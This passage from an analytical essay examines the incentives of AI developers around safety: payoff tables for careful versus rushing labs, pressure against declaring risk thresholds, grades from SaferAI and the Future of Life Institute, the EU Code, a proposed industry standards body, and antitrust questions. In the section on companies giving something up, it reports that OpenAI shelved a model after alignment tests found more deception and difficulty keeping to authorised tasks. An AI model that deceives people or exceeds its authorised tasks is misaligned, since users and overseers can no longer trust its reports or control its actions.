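Anthropic's public argument is mostly about the right-hand column, where a careful developer falls behind reckless ones. The left-hand column is less flattering to Anthropic, because the company gains by rushing even when it is certain that its rival is careful. To its credit, Anthropic has committed to matching careful competitors, and it would give up that gain by doing so.

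A conditional promise can improve the outcome if each company can see what the other is doing. If the rival will rush as soon as the company does, rushing leads to a payoff of 4 instead of 11, so the company does better by staying careful and getting 10. This is the best argument for competitor clauses, but it depends on quick and reliable verification. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the companies' recent calls for an option to pause do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would lift it, or who would decide.

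A regulator can solve the problem more directly by fining companies for rushing. A fine of 2 reduces the bottom row of the table to 9 and 2, which makes being careful the better choice in both columns. A company could therefore sincerely support a law and still refuse to act alone. But it could also keep refusing indefinitely while lobbying to weaken the law, so its lobbying matters as much as its essays in judging whether its support is sincere.

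### Why a costly duty makes a threshold harder to declare

As GovAI warned about Anthropic's old policy, costly duties give a developer a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

Two honest bodies could set different thresholds for requiring filters, one at a 1% chance of danger and the other at 9%, because they disagree about how bad a missed danger would be. Incentives can produce the same gap. If society wants filters above a 1% chance, a developer that pays the full cost of the filters but would suffer only a tenth of the harm would prefer to wait until the chance reaches about 9%. At 5%, the public would want filters and the developer would not, even if they agreed on the evidence.

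Incentives can affect safety decisions without anyone lying. Managers can ask for one more round of tests, give more weight to the reassuring result, or decide that the policy doesn't cover the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model. That may have been correct, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations.

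The record since then is mixed. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the rating was expensive and embarrassing. Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met in November 2026, nine months after removing the implied promise to pause. The timing fits GovAI's warning, but one case is weak evidence, and the models had also improved.

When crossing a threshold triggers only light duties, developers have less reason to avoid declaring it, but people are less protected. One way to reduce this trade-off is to add earlier steps, as Google does with its tracked levels, which call for a proportionate response before a model reaches a critical level. Managers have less reason to resist each of several small steps than one large one. Another way is to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

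### What the grading studies found

Two groups have tried to measure how good the companies' promises are. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

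The researchers then calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it adopted the highest-scoring practices found at any company for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practices combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

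The gaps are better evidence of motive than the totals. The largest gap is in governance, where other industries have decades of experience. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors without any new science, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. If scientific uncertainty were the main problem, companies should have the most trouble analysing risks. The low 39% suggests that even the best of them have trouble with this, but the gap there is smaller.

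Uncertainty doesn't easily explain those omissions. Incentives could, because an independent risk officer can delay a launch, but so could inexperience or a shortage of staff. The study also graded documents rather than conduct, so it could miss good auditors that a company didn't mention, or give credit for promised auditors that the company ignores. And because the criteria describe an ideal that the researchers chose, a score of 18% doesn't measure how safe a company is.

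The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is broader. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and whistleblowing as well as safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 3, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
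| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

No company scored above a D+ for its plans to deal with existential risks. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The last finding is better evidence about incentives than a low grade, because it compares what the same company does for two audiences.

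The graders have their own leanings. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its president, Max Tegmark, accuses the companies of racing to the bottom. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The ranking also suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always lead to the worst policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face the fiercest competition and have a great deal to lose from a delay, yet they have the three highest grades. This may be because they can afford more safety staff and attract more scrutiny.

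### When companies gave something up

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and no outside body had ordered OpenAI to do it.

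Stopping the launch was still partly in OpenAI's own interest. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in, so another accident would have harmed it more than one a year earlier. A framework is meant to let internal tests stop a launch, and the decision does show that they can.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer example. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model and lost the contract. The refusal didn't make the product more attractive to this customer, which wanted fewer restrictions, though it may have pleased employees and other customers. The index's reviewers also criticised Anthropic for other military work, so one refusal doesn't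 establish the company's general motives.

### Reasons to sign the EU Code, and reasons not to

A company's signature on the EU Code is weaker evidence of good intentions than it may appear, because a company could sign for purely practical reasons. Signatories get a more predictable relationship with the AI Office, for example. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it cited transparency, safety and accountability, but also an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s.

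Meta refused to sign the EU AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. That concern may have been sincere, or Meta may have wanted to avoid detailed commitments. Meta must still comply with the underlying law, which limits what it could gain by refusing. The index grades don't correspond to who signed. Meta came fourth, above two signatories, xAI and Mistral, which both received failing grades.

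### Governments and standards bodies have incentives too

Governments buy AI, hope to profit from it and fear that other countries will get ahead. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of the model's release. Yet the Pentagon had wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology. Both positions make sense for a government that puts national advantage first, but they give developers little guidance on how dangerous a model has to be before people should stop using it.

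Politics also affects which risks a document includes. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework at about the time the EU made it compulsory to cover harmful manipulation. The difference comes from a disagreement between the two governments about whether officials should deal with the subject, not from new measurements.

Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last in the index. A European Commission that wants a European champion could find it awkward to enforce the EU's rules against Mistral first. There is no public evidence that the Commission has held back for this reason.

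Standards bodies need companies to adopt their standards and to supply experts who can write them, because engineers who have built the systems know things that officials don't. Anthropic says it works with NIST on strengthening its framework, and it co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops safety standards. A body that depends on its users' expertise and goodwill will find it easier to agree on a procedure than on a danger level that might stop one of them from selling a product. NIST and ISO therefore have a reason to leave out such levels, apart from the scientific difficulty of setting them.

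### Attempts to change the payoffs

The companies have proposed an industry regulator. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

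Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

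The AI body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, most brokers have to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI body has no announced enforcement powers, and no federal agency would supervise it. In the payoff example, it would need to impose a penalty greater than 1, and leaving would have to be worse for a member than accepting the penalty. Common tests and certified auditors would still be useful, because conditional promises fail when companies can't verify each other's safeguards. But a rival outside the body could keep rushing.

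Antitrust law complicates any such agreement. Competition authorities normally want to stop rivals from jointly delaying products, since companies can use the same kind of agreement to keep prices high. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

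The companies disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step because it could permit companies to share test methods and incident reports while leaving agreements about launch dates to the law, where a government can supervise them.

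Legislation would change the incentives for every company at once, including those that refuse to join a voluntary body, so the details of what companies lobby for are revealing. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

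Parts of the leaked bill are reasonably defensible. A high standard of proof protects companies from arbitrary or political bans, which Anthropic had particular reason to fear after its disputes with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. One national rule is also easier to follow than many state ones. But those provisions would also have helped Anthropic, and they were weaker than what it had told the industry to do. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, a developer at the highest thresholds should make a strong argument that its model is safe, whereas the bill would have made the government prove that the model was dangerous.
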